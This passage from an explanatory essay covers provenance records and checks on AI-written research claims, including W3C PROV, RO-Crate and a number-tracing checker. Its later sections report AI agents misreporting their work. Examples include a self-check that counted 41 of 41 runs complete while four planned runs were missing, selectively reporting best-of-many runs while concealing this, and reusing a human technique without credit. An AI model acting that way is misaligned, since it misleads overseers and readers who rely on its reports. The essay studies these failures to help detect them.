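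Honest authors may also lack the facts needed to describe an AI system's contribution. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) is unusually frank in stating that OpenAI's Codex drafted substantial parts of the text and helped design the experiments, and that the record of exact model versions is incomplete. *AICID* (2026) proposes unique identifiers for AI contributors. These would let readers find out which system a statement refers to and who operated it, but someone would still have to record what the system did.

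Specific statements are easier to check than a general one such as "AI assisted with the proofs", which gives an outsider nothing to test. In two sentences, *Restrictions to a principal A₁-subgroup* (2026) names Claude Opus 5.5 and identifies the lemma, proposition and remark that grew out of its suggestions. In a discussion preserved in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a mathematician asked how much of a project's code a language model had written, how much a person had written, and how much a person had edited after a model wrote it. The developer answered by naming the files that a model had generated. An outsider can test such an answer if the project keeps a history of changes to each file.

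The dialog report relies less on memory, but Eigner and colleagues have packaged it as instructions for an AI agent, so an AI system may judge its own contribution. The person confirms the borderline cases and chooses how much to keep private. Verbatim quotations limit what either the person or the AI system can distort, provided readers can see the whole conversation and not only the quoted passages.

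Even a complete log records only what went through the computer. It could show that Aletheia received three requests and no hints, but not which problems the mathematicians discussed in person and decided not to give it.

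## Provenance: recording where a claim came from

Provenance records what a claim or artifact came from, which activity produced it, and who or what directed that activity. A reader who doubts a number in a report can use this record to trace the number back to the experiment behind it, whereas a log lists events in the order they happened.

### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes PROV, a widely used standard for provenance records. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three types of thing. Entities are things with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a painting or an idea. Each edited version of a file is a new entity. Activities take place over time and use or produce entities, as when someone runs a program or prints a book. Agents bear some form of responsibility for an activity or an entity, and they can be people, organisations or software.

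Four relations do most of the work of connecting them:

- `used`: an activity drew on an entity.
- `wasGeneratedBy`: an activity produced an entity that did not exist before.
- `wasDerivedFrom`: an earlier entity affected what a later one turned out to be.
- `wasAttributedTo`: an agent bears some responsibility for an entity.

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) illustrates provenance records with a blogger named Betty, who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The record traces the chart to figures grouped by region, and those figures to a government dataset and a list of regions. It also names Derek, who grouped the figures and drew the chart for a company called Chart Generators Inc. Betty can then look for the mistake in the dataset, the grouping or the drawing, and she knows whom to ask.

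PROV uses "responsibility" loosely enough that a grammar checker can be an agent, although people wouldn't hold it accountable for a document. The `actedOnBehalfOf` relation names the person or organisation that delegated the work and keeps some responsibility for the outcome. A record can therefore list an AI system as the agent that wrote a sentence without making it an author.

### Tracing one number

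Suppose a report contains the sentence "The new classifier reached 84.2% accuracy on the test set." The result is new, so a citation can't support it. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) argues that a reported number should be traceable to the code version, data, random seed, software environment, logs and outputs behind it.

In this invented case, an AI research agent tested the classifier on version 3 of a dataset. It used random seed 17 and the code in commit 7c1e, a commit being a labelled snapshot of a project's files. Run 42 classified 4,210 of 5,000 test examples correctly and saved both counts in a result file. A script divided one count by the other and put 84.2% in cell B3 of a table. A language model then wrote the sentence from the table. In PROV's notation, with the environment and logs left out for brevity, the record looks like this:

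```
used(run-42, data-v3)
used(run-42, code-7c1e)
used(run-42, seed-17)
wasGeneratedBy(results-42, run-42)
wasDerivedFrom(results-42, data-v3)

used(make-table, results-42)
wasGeneratedBy(cell-B3, make-table)
wasDerivedFrom(cell-B3, results-42)

used(write-draft, cell-B3)
wasGeneratedBy(sentence-1, write-draft)
wasDerivedFrom(sentence-1, cell-B3)
wasAttributedTo(sentence-1, writing-model)
```

Starting at the bottom, a reader can trace the sentence to the cell, the cell to the result file, and the file to the run with its data, code and seed. If one piece is missing, the sentence looks the same, but the reader can't answer the question that piece would have answered.

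| Missing piece | What the reader can no longer tell |
|---|---|
| Data version | Whether the run used version 3 or an earlier version with test examples that also appeared in the training data |
| Code commit | How the program decided that an answer was correct |
| Seed | Whether a rerun that gives 83.7% points to an error or to ordinary random variation |
| Link from result file to run | Whether an experiment produced the counts or a model made them up |
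| Link from cell to result file | Whether 84.2% belongs to run 42 or to a run that tested something else |
| Link from sentence to cell | Which of the table's results the sentence describes |
| Attribution | Which system wrote the sentence |

The `wasDerivedFrom` lines are needed because the other relations join the same items without showing which inputs an output came from. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced the picture, but the picture does not derive from that paint. Likewise, a table-making script might read the result files from run 41, which tested the old classifier and scored 84.2%, and run 42, which tested the new one and scored 81.9%. If the script put the old score in the new classifier's row, the record would still correctly state that the script had used both files, and only the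 derivation line for that cell would expose the mistake.

In PROV, whoever writes the record decides when one thing derives from another, so a recorded derivation can be wrong. Someone still has to open the file and compare the numbers, though software can do some of this.

Even a complete and accurate chain for run 42 would not include the 41 runs before it. If the agent tried 42 variations and reported the best, the reader needs records of the others as well. A claim can also derive from a source that doesn't fully support it. If the model had written "84.2% accuracy, which shows that the classifier understands the images", the sentence would still derive from cell B3, but the cell would support only the accuracy figure.

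### Packages and single assertions

PROV relations are of little use to a reader who can't obtain the files they refer to. *RO-Crate Metadata Specification 1.2* (Sefton, Ó Carragáin and colleagues, 2025) defines RO-Crate, a format that packages the relations with the files. In its simplest form, an RO-Crate is a folder with one metadata file at the top, which lists the other files and their relationships. Both programs and people can read the metadata.

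*Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) extended the format to cover computations. Each run becomes an "action" that links to its software, inputs and outputs, and to the person or organisation that performed it. In the invented example, the action would list the code as its instrument, the dataset and seed as its inputs, and the result file as its output.

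Leo and colleagues offer three levels of detail for recording a computation. One describes separate programs run by hand, another treats a whole automated workflow as a single action, and the most detailed describes every step within the workflow. They mapped their terms to PROV, and developers have built the extension into six workflow systems. Leo and colleagues also distinguish the plan for a computation from the record of what happened when it ran. This matters for agents because a report can easily describe a test that was planned but never run.

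An RO-Crate mostly describes files, whereas a nanopublication describes a single assertion. A nanopublication has three parts. The assertion might be that the new classifier has an accuracy of 0.842 on version 3 of the test set. The provenance records that this result came from run 42. The publication information gives the nanopublication's creator, its date and perhaps a licence. Because provenance and publication information are separate, a curator can publish an assertion from someone else's experiment without appearing to have done it.

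Nanopublications express all three parts as short statements that a computer can search, so if run 42 turned out to be faulty, a program could find every assertion that depends on it. The format suits measurements better than interpretations. An interpretation such as "The method works because it discourages memorisation" is hard to reduce to such statements without losing the qualifications a careful author would add.

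### What AI agents add

Conventional workflow software mostly follows steps a person set in advance. An AI agent may choose each step after seeing the outcome of the last, so its prompts and the model's responses are part of a finding's history. Developers usually store these as a chronological log. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentTrails* that such a log obscures which artifacts depended on which actions.

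*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to individual model calls and tool runs. Its records link each prompt to the model that received it, the settings, the response, and the tool that acted on the response. These items are linked in the same network as ordinary data and computations. The team built the design into Flowcept, an open-source system for capturing provenance. A programmer adds a marker to each tool and a wrapper around the model, and Flowcept then records every call.

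Their test case comes from a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. As the printer builds a part, sensors collect data on each layer. A physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings for the next layer, a program scores them, and a language model picks one. Each choice affects the next, so one bad decision can spoil the layers above it. With the provenance record, an engineer can trace a strange choice back to its prompt and sensor data, or forward to every later decision it influenced.

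The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so Souza and colleagues ran their queries on a workflow that mimicked the real one. They showed that the software could answer the queries, but did not measure how much it failed to capture or whether engineers found errors faster with it.

PROV-AGENT would record the model call that produced the sentence about 84.2%, but the response might contain hundreds of other sentences. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives each claim its own record. The record points to the claim's evidence and can specify which field to read, what value it contains and how that value bears on the claim. A person or program that checks the claim adds a verdict, along with its own identity and version. A later verdict can disagree with an earlier one but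 can't overwrite it.

In one example, a draft gives a result as 87.4 when the metrics file has 84.7. The claim's record links to the file, and a checking program adds a failed verdict with both numbers. A reviewer can then retrieve every claim in the final report that failed a check or has no evidence, without reading the log. The design also records rejected candidates and human interventions, so it could show that run 42 was the best of many.

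Of the recent designs, this one comes closest to what a sceptical reader needs, but so far it is only a specification, and Yin and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory report no implementation. They suggest a sensible test in which reviewers look for unsupported claims, some using the new records and others using the best records available today. They leave open how finely to divide a report into claims, which could determine whether the scheme is practical.

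*Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how people use AI while preparing a paper. Its "AI research object" is a package that documents a researcher's interactions with a model, including the model's version and settings, the prompts, the outputs and the researcher's later edits. A one-page card summarises the package for readers.

Binkyte and colleagues built one demonstration, in which a small Llama model organised researchers' reading notes into a draft literature review. They prompted the model to use only the supplied papers and to flag anything the notes did not support. They present it as a proof of feasibility and did not test whether the package helps reviewers. Their list of released files includes the notes, prompt templates and edited logs, but no record of human edits, although the framework calls for one. They state in the card that they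 verified all claims and references, but readers cannot confirm that they did.

Open-Science, a research workbench from the Singapore company AIPOCH, saves a research session's conversation, the code that ran, each version of each file, and any reviews of those versions. It exports the whole session as a .science package, a single compressed file with RO-Crate metadata. Another user can import the package and continue the session in a separate copy.

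*AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes a test of the package on a session with a deliberate mistake. The data were five points on a straight line with a mean of 7, but the first version of the summary gave the mean as 8. A reviewing program caught the error, and the corrected second version passed review. The developers then changed the summary again without requesting another review. After export and import, the failed review was still attached to the first version and the successful one to the second, while the third appeared as unreviewed. A statistical test that was planned but never run was still recorded as only planned. Every field the developers compared survived the transfer.

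This was one small session, and both copies were on the same installation. The developers also put the same conversation, files and reviews in an ordinary folder with a good index, and the folder contained the answers to all seven of their questions about the session. A careful researcher could therefore provide much of the same evidence without special software. But the package keeps the connections automatically when someone moves or trims the session, and few people index their folders that well.

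The test also showed that the workbench recorded no direct links from results to their input data, either in this session or in a second example. A reader could work out the inputs from the code, but a record of the 84.2% example would lack the line `used(run-42, data-v3)`.

### Objections to keeping such records

Nobody will read the complete log of a Kosmos run, but a reader with a provenance record needs only the part that leads to the claim being checked. For the 84.2% figure, that part was twelve lines. Length is still a problem for whoever stores and organises the rest. Yin and colleagues suggest keeping simple identifiers for most artifacts and detailed evidence for selected claims. Binkyte and colleagues would leave out exploratory uses of AI that did not materially affect the results. This exclusion is risky because authors may sincerely regard an agent's failed attempts as exploration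 and leave them out.

Prompts and data may also be confidential, as with patient records or an unpatched security flaw. Authors can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. Binkyte and colleagues propose giving reviewers the hashes and a summary, and giving a trusted auditor edited logs. Yin and colleagues add that the record should still show that a hidden item exists, so readers can tell private evidence from missing evidence.

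When the .science developers tried to leave files out of a package, the workbench let them withhold an unused note, which it marked as withheld, but not the data file that the calculation had used. A hash can prove that the auditor and the author have the same file, but not that the file contains good data, so the public has to rely on the auditor.

The model's own explanations raise a different problem, because its stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. Souza and colleagues answer one of the printer queries, about the reasoning behind a decision, by retrieving the model's response. A provenance record should therefore include an explanation only as another output. The record can reliably show what the model received, what it returned and what happened next. An engineer could test whether a particular score influenced the model's choice by changing the score, repeating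 the call several times and checking whether the choice changed. The problem affects an agent's decision to discard run 41, but not the 84.2% figure, which a script calculated.

Anyone who controls a record can edit it. Yin and colleagues recommend digital signatures, which tie an entry to the holder of a secret key, and hash chains, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. Changing an old entry then breaks every later link. Someone who holds the key and the whole log could still rebuild the chain without being detected, unless an outsider had kept a copy of its latest hash. Robert Hooke's proposed register of signed experiments was also meant to guard against tampering. Signatures reveal later changes to an entry, but they don't prevent someone from signing a false one.

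Finally, rerunning a language model may give a different output. Binkyte and colleagues note that this can happen even with a fixed seed, and that companies may not reveal enough about their models for outsiders to recreate the conditions. This doesn't matter for many claims, because if an agent writes a program that produces the result, a reader can rerun the program without the agent. The .science developers reran a saved script on a fixed copy of clinical-trial registry data and reproduced two tables exactly.

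The problem is more serious when the model's output is the data, as when a model reads 5,000 medical notes and labels each one. In that case, the authors should save the labels so that others can repeat the analysis, and run the labelling several times to show how much the final number varies.

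## Traceability: testing whether reported numbers match the work

Many papers by AI agents come without a provenance record linking each number to the run that produced it, so a reader who doubts a figure has to reconstruct the link from whatever files the agent left. For example, a hypothetical claim that a new classifier reaches 84.2% accuracy is traceable if a result file gives that figure for the new classifier on the same test set. If the files give the figure only for the old classifier, the claim is misattributed. If the figure appears nowhere, the agent may have made it up or may have calculated it while drafting without saving the calculation, so a missing number does not prove fabrication.

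### Fifteen open problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine AI agents the same fifteen research problems and released the files the agents left behind. Ten scientists, nearly all from American national laboratories, had proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a list of conditions. It then had to run experiments and submit a new paper with code and logs, with no time limit. Under the conditions, every number in the paper had to trace to an entry in the logs.

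OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents that wrote the submissions, judged each of the 135 submissions four times against a list of specific questions. Only 21 passed every question about integrity. Astra wrote 11 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4. No submission met all the scientists' conditions. A paper failed the integrity test if it failed a single question. That is a harsh rule, but every paper by the other six agents would still have failed if the pass mark had been 90% of the integrity questions.

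The judge found mismatches between paper and code in 90 submissions, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and claims of work the agent had never completed in 68. Only two submissions contained results that an agent had typed into the code and presented as computed.

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had accepted its own checks too easily. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to confirm that every experiment had run, but the program checked against the schedule instead of the plan. It reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs were missing. The output was a genuine record, but a reader who found it in the logs would have wrongly believed that every planned experiment had run.

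### Labelling 256 numbers by hand

A failed integrity check does not show whether an agent invented a number or took it from the wrong place. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) used the released files to distinguish the two. They first counted failures by type of question across all 540 judgments, four for each submission. The failure rate was 52% for questions about whether the paper matched the code, 38% for questions about tracing numbers, and 1% for questions about hard-coded values. In typical cases, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

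Alfaqeeh and colleagues interpret this as loose reporting rather than fabrication, which is a little generous because the tenth run never happened.

They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Among the other 211, 158 were traceable, 47 existed in the files only for a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 were not in the files at all. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%, came from the wrong source. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had accepted, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%.

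One paper reported a fidelity (a measure of closeness to the intended state) of 0.9992 for its new quantum method, but the files give that value for the baseline method. Another reported a standard deviation from a different run as its method's error. A third presented the result of a single seed as the average of three seeds. Such mistakes can mislead readers as badly as an invented number, because they can give a new method the baseline's score.

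Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier literature, some looked like quantities the agent had derived while writing, and some had no visible source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues classify none of them as fabricated.

The four-in-five figure is weaker evidence against fabrication than it looks, because an invented number will often appear somewhere in the files by chance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered the last digits of reported values to make them wrong, and 87% of the altered values still matched a number in the files. Leaving out large blocks of raw data reduced this to 72%. Even if agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, a labeller might have found most of them "in the wrong place". One paper's figure of 1.57 for the extra operations in a quantum circuit matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which looks more like a coincidence than a mix-up.

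The kind of mistake the labellers found is better evidence for misattribution. An agent that reports a baseline's score to four decimal places under the new method's name has probably copied the wrong entry. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute only a few cases to unrelated lines such as timers, but they give no count for each pattern. Misattribution clearly happens often in these papers, though its exact share is uncertain.

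### How the checker works

Older tools for checking published numbers look for contradictions within a paper. One, statcheck, recalculates the p-values in psychology papers from the other reported statistics, and it found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers examined. A misattributed number can pass such a test because it may be consistent with the rest of the paper.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that looks for the source of reported numbers instead. It uses fixed rules and no language model, so the same input always gets the same verdict.

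1. **Collect the claims.** The program extracts numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, and skips those with only one significant digit. It also keeps the nearby words, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table.
2. **Collect the evidence.** It gathers every number in the agent's result files and logs, along with its label and file name. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, since writing a number down there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
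3. **Match the value.** A claim matches an entry if the entry rounds to the reported number. For percentages, 0.0804 also matches 8.04%.
4. **Score the context.** The program sets aside bulk data and measures how many words each matching entry shares with the text around the claim. It keeps the best score.
5. **Try ten decoys.** It repeats the search with ten nearby wrong values, moving the last decimal place up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.
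6. **Give a verdict.** It certifies a claim if the context score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's. It labels a claim "untraced" if no entry outside the bulk data matches, and "unattributed" in all other cases.

The context score is:

score = shared words / (√(words in either context) × √(words around the claim))

Suppose 9 distinct words surround a claim, 4 of them also appear in an entry's label, and the two contexts together contain 16 distinct words. The score is 4 / (4 × 3), or 0.33. Long, general labels score lower because they add words to either context.

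The decoys guard against coincidental matches, since in a file with hundreds of similar results under similar labels, a wrong value may score as well as the right one. The program calculates a p-value by adding one to the number of decoys that score at least as high as the claim, then dividing by 11. If no decoy scores that high, the p-value is 1/11, or 0.09, which is under the limit of 0.1. One such decoy raises it to 0.18, and the claim fails.

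In one submission, the agent wrote that "the high-density half-chain entropy rises" to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in its files round to that value. The better match, labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits` with the value 0.87487, scores 0.38. No decoy scores as high, so the checker certifies the claim. The human labeller also judged it traceable.

Another agent reported a result of 0.1000 for a model trained on raw sensor readings. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, so a simple search would accept it. But the best match, a configuration setting, has a match score of 0.11, and the checker leaves the claim unattributed. The labeller agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

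That second case missed the threshold by only 0.01. In one part of the labelled sample, the checker missed 37 traceable claims, 13 of which also fell just short of the threshold, often because the sentence contained many numbers, which lowered the score. The checker can therefore label a claim "unattributed" either because its number is wrong or because its sentence contains many other numbers.

### What certification is worth

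The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and 78 of those 85 were traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the thresholds before labelling anything, so they could not have tuned them to the labels. On eight submissions held out for a final test, 27 of 29 certified claims were traceable.

The checker is reliable when it certifies a number, but it certifies few. In the final test, it certified about 23% of the results and found about a third of the traceable ones. Most of the claims it did not certify were also traceable (an estimated 57% in the final test and 72% in the earlier sample), so "not verified" does not mean "false".

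Merely searching the files for a number has the opposite fault of accepting most unsupported numbers, 87% in the final test and 95% in the earlier sample. An author's reply that a figure "is in the logs" therefore gives the reader almost no evidence that the work supports it.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the same instructions and three best-matching entries that the human labellers saw. The table compares the methods on the 129 results not used to tune any method. Of these results, 94 were traceable and 35 were not.

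| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 94) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 94 | 33 |
| Checker | 51 | 6 |
| Language model | 91 | 11 |
| Checker and language model both accept | 51 | 1 |

The language model recognised nearly all the sound numbers, but it accepted misattributed numbers more readily than the checker did, passing 19 of the 47 in the whole labelled sample. It also relied on the checker's search to find the entries it read. Alfaqeeh and colleagues sensibly suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review. Of the uncertified claims that the model labelled traceable, 80% were traceable.

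A certified number may still come from a bad experiment. In the experiment for the AI Scientist's workshop paper, the training data included test examples. The checker could have certified accuracy figures from such a run without detecting the overlap.

Agents could make checking easier by inserting numbers into a paper directly from labelled result files instead of retyping them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend this and expect it to remove most of the misattribution they saw. It would prevent copying errors, but a script can still read the wrong run's file.

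### Differences between agents and between judges

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on as many submissions as their computers could handle and obtained results for 99. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. They attribute the gap to differences in how traceable the numbers are, not in how easy the files are to search. Their evidence is that the checker found about half of the claims labelled traceable, both for Sol and for the other agents combined.

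That can't be the whole explanation. If 76% of Astra's numbers received a certificate and about 92% of certificates are correct, the checker must have found at least 70% of Astra's traceable numbers, which is twice its usual rate. Astra's files were probably easier to match as well. The Astra figure also comes from only four papers, with 113 numbers in total.

Claude Opus 5.5's checked papers passed an average of 93% of the judge's integrity questions, but the checker certified only 14% of their numbers. The judge had between two and three questions about tracing numbers for each paper, so it may have examined the main results and missed the rest. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of the uncertified claims, they found that some numbers were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, while the agent had computed others during writing and never saved them.

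Astra, an OpenAI model, had judged a contest that OpenAI's agents won, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and questions. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while Astra had passed 6, and the two agreed on 22 of the 30. Both ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and those with openly released models third, which makes it less likely that Astra's ranking was simple favouritism. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with so few papers this could be chance.

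Each judge was consistent when it graded the same paper again, so the difference between 6 and 12 is not noise. It could come from the models or from the software and file access each one had. No person settled the disagreements, so nobody knows which judge was more accurate. The figure of 21 passes out of 135 therefore depends on the choice of judge.

The human labels have weaknesses too. Both labellers belonged to the research team. They agreed on 94% of the 48 claims they both examined, but only after the first labeller had revised four labels that broke the written rules. That labeller also relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the first labels. Fifteen stayed the same and the other five all moved towards "wrong source", so the earlier labels may have understated the agents' errors. All the numbers come from one benchmark in computational science, where agents save results as text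 that a program can search. A laboratory that keeps its measurements in images or notebooks would need a different tool.

### Real numbers chosen from many runs

A number can come from exactly the experiment a paper describes and still mislead if the agent ran that experiment many times and reported the best result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a case from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Epoch compared their results with those of a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

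Both agents struggled and began repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's report did not mention them. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. Sol's achieved at most 35% of the human technique's gain, and 15% once Epoch excluded the parts outside the task's rules and allowed for slower training.

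Repeating a run and reporting only the best score can make a useless technique look effective. Suppose the technique scores the same as the baseline on average, and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then beat the baseline by about 1.5 points on average. The checker could certify that score, because the run happened and its log is genuine.

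Owen and Bye are unsure whether the agents were cheating, confused or inconsistent, and two agents on one task can't show how common the practice is. Into the Unknown reports that Astra failed submissions on only 5% of its questions about selective reporting. Selective reporting may be rarer in those submissions, or it may be harder for a judge to spot.

Boyle reported his failed trials, and an automatic list of every run and its score would likewise show readers what the agent left out. A better safeguard is to choose a technique from the earlier runs, then rerun it with new seeds and report only the new scores, because luck in the earlier runs won't carry over.

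The same test showed that tracing every number in a report to its run may not reveal whose ideas the report uses. GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch tested later, scored highest by partly rebuilding the human technique. It had probably seen the paper in training, and it searched the supplied code for the technique's name, but its report never mentioned the technique.

### References to papers that do not exist

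Citations can fail in the opposite way, by naming a source that does not exist. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The software flagged references it could not find online, and a person then checked them. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 such references from 53 papers in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. Three to five reviewers had read each of those papers, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026).

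Some of the references are absurd. One lists its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another credits a real paper to John Doe and Jane Smith. Other errors are harder to spot, such as a real title with invented co-authors or an identifier that leads to an unrelated article.

Most of these papers presumably had human authors who used AI for some of the writing, so they can't show how often research agents invent references. GPTZero also has a product to sell, and it infers from the type of error that a language model was responsible. One team responded that something had gone wrong in generating its reference and supplied the existing paper it had meant to cite, which the false reference had hidden.

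Other counts suggest that the problem is growing, though the rates are still low. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large studies, one of which found a fabricated reference in 1 of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and 1 of every 277 in early 2026. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Arnold, Camp and colleagues (2026) checked suspicious references by hand and found 3 invented ones in a computing-education conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

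Checking that a reference exists is much like searching the files for a reported number. It would catch a reference to "Firstname Lastname", but not a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support. To catch the second error, someone has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. Kosmos cited a source for every statement, yet some of the statements it drew from the literature failed when scientists tested them.

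## Claim status: generated, checked or merely asserted

"AI-generated" describes where a claim came from, while "checked" and "merely asserted" describe its support. A merely asserted claim has no recorded check behind it. An AI-generated claim may be well checked, as when a computer verifies every line of a lemma that an AI research agent produced, and a person's claim may be merely asserted, as when a professor states from memory that a drug is safe. Readers also need to know which check a claim has passed, because a program that confirms a reference exists, or finds a reported number in the right result file, has checked only that.

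Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, express the separation as a formula. For a claim g, O(g) runs from 0 if people did the work to 1 if language models did. V(g) is 1 if people have completed the verification that this kind of claim needs, and 0 if they haven't. P(g) is 1 if a report presents the claim as warranted, and R(g) is the set of people who take responsibility for it. Their rule is:

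P(g) = 1 ⇒ V(g) = 1 and R(g) ≠ ∅

In words, nobody should present a claim as warranted until verification is complete and at least one identifiable person answers for it. The rule doesn't include O(g), so the same standard applies whoever or whatever did the work. Meeting this standard isn't enough to justify a claim, because a completed check may show that the claim lacks support.

A yes-or-no value for V(g) is too coarse for readers, because it gives the same score to a claim whose reference somebody looked up and to one that three laboratories replicated. A claim's origin also still matters somewhat in practice, because it suggests which errors to look for, such as swapped digits from a tired researcher or a made-up reference from a language model.

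### Whether a machine's output is an assertion

Some philosophers treat assertion as a commitment. Charles Sanders Peirce compared it to swearing an oath, since a person who asserts something accepts a penalty if it proves false. Robert Brandom, in *Asserting* (1983), held that the speaker also must justify the claim when challenged and entitles others to repeat it. An actor who shouts "Fire!" during a play makes no such commitment.

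On this view, a language model's output is not an assertion until a person or organisation adopts it. The model can produce a justification on request, but it faces no consequences if the claim is false. Its output may still be good evidence. A thermometer makes no assertions, but people rely on its readings because they know how it works and how often it is wrong.

Timothy Williamson's rival account is that people should assert only what they know. By that rule, an author who signs an unread draft has made many improper assertions, even if every sentence turns out to be true. The two accounts differ on what assertion is, but the author is at fault under both, because they can't justify the claims and don't know that they are true.

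Stoyanov and Ilieva ask that a researcher who takes responsibility for a claim understand the essential chain of evidence and reasoning behind it, and be ready to explain, defend or reconsider it. This is demanding but possible, and it does not require the researcher to be able to reproduce every technical step. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted work in information theory, adds that a clear final text does not show that any person understands or endorses its claims. It recommends that papers state who verified the indispensable steps.

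An agent's draft that nobody has adopted has weaker standing than a merely asserted claim, because no one has promised to answer for it. Publishing the draft under a person's name makes that person answerable for every sentence, including those they did not read.

### What each check rules out

| Check | What a pass makes unlikely | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source lookup | An invented reference or, if the checker reads the passage, a misreported one | The source itself |
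| Rerunning code | Invented output, or a result that depends on a lost setting | The data, or the match between the code and its description |
| Independent replication | An accident of one dataset, laboratory or run | A mistake built into the shared method |
| Review by another model | Errors the reviewing model can recognise | Errors that both models make |
| Expert reading | Errors a specialist notices in the time available | Long calculations, and anything the text leaves out |
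| Formal proof | A gap in the logic | The match between the formal statement and the sentence in the report |

Eigner and colleagues recommend checking AI-produced results with tools that are trusted for different reasons. They add a "fidelity audit" to determine whether each check addressed the claim as stated, because a check can succeed at something slightly different from what the reader needs.

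Feng and colleagues found that Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, rarely invented papers once it had been trained to use web search, but did misreport real ones. In one answer it credited a "classical result" to a 1976 paper by Galambos, which exists but does not contain the result. A checker who only searched for the title would have passed the citation.

*AIPOCH Open-Science* reports a rerun of its clinical-trial analysis that screened 93 trial records and excluded 13. The matching tables could not show whether the saved copy of the registry was complete or whether the rule for excluding those 13 made sense.

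Expert reading can find deeper problems, but it takes time and depends on someone asking the right question. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, several mathematicians had been checking it intensively for two months when one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed a year to repair it.

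### Review states in two systems

Two recent systems record what has happened to each piece of work. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026), in *TRACE*, describe TRACE-OS, software that they released in October for research teams working with AI agents. It gives each piece of work one of seven states, which record:

- no review so far
- a review by a model only
- acceptance by a person
- acceptance by a delegated actor
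- a request for corrections
- a refusal
- a review by someone or something that the record does not identify

Only "accepted by a person" and "accepted by a delegated actor" count as acceptance. A delegated actor may be an AI agent, but the record must name the researcher who authorised it, and that researcher stays accountable. If the agent that did the work also judges it, TRACE-OS records that judgement as a self-review.

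The central rule is that acceptance is "declared, never inferred". Software must not treat silence, or the arrival of a draft in the shared folder, as approval. This is a good rule, but declaring acceptance takes very little effort. If a researcher tells the agent "that looks fine", the agent will record the decision in the researcher's name, along with those words and the version under discussion. The state becomes "accepted by a person" regardless of how long the researcher spent on the work.

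TRACE-OS keeps checks in a separate record, which lists the item examined, the criterion, the result and its limits. Readers can look there to see whether anyone checked a number. If that record is empty, the number is merely asserted, even though a named person has accepted it. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite have used the software on their own project and in workshops, but they have not yet run their planned comparison of teams with and without it.

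F(AI)²R, a project at the German Aerospace Center, grades individual claims and sources. Its *Provenance verification* (2026) lists seven states and how many items in the project's own manuscript had reached each by May. The descriptions in the table follow the states' names.

| State | Description | Items |
|---|---|---|
| unverified | No check yet | 0 |
| needs-research | Needs a source | 2 |
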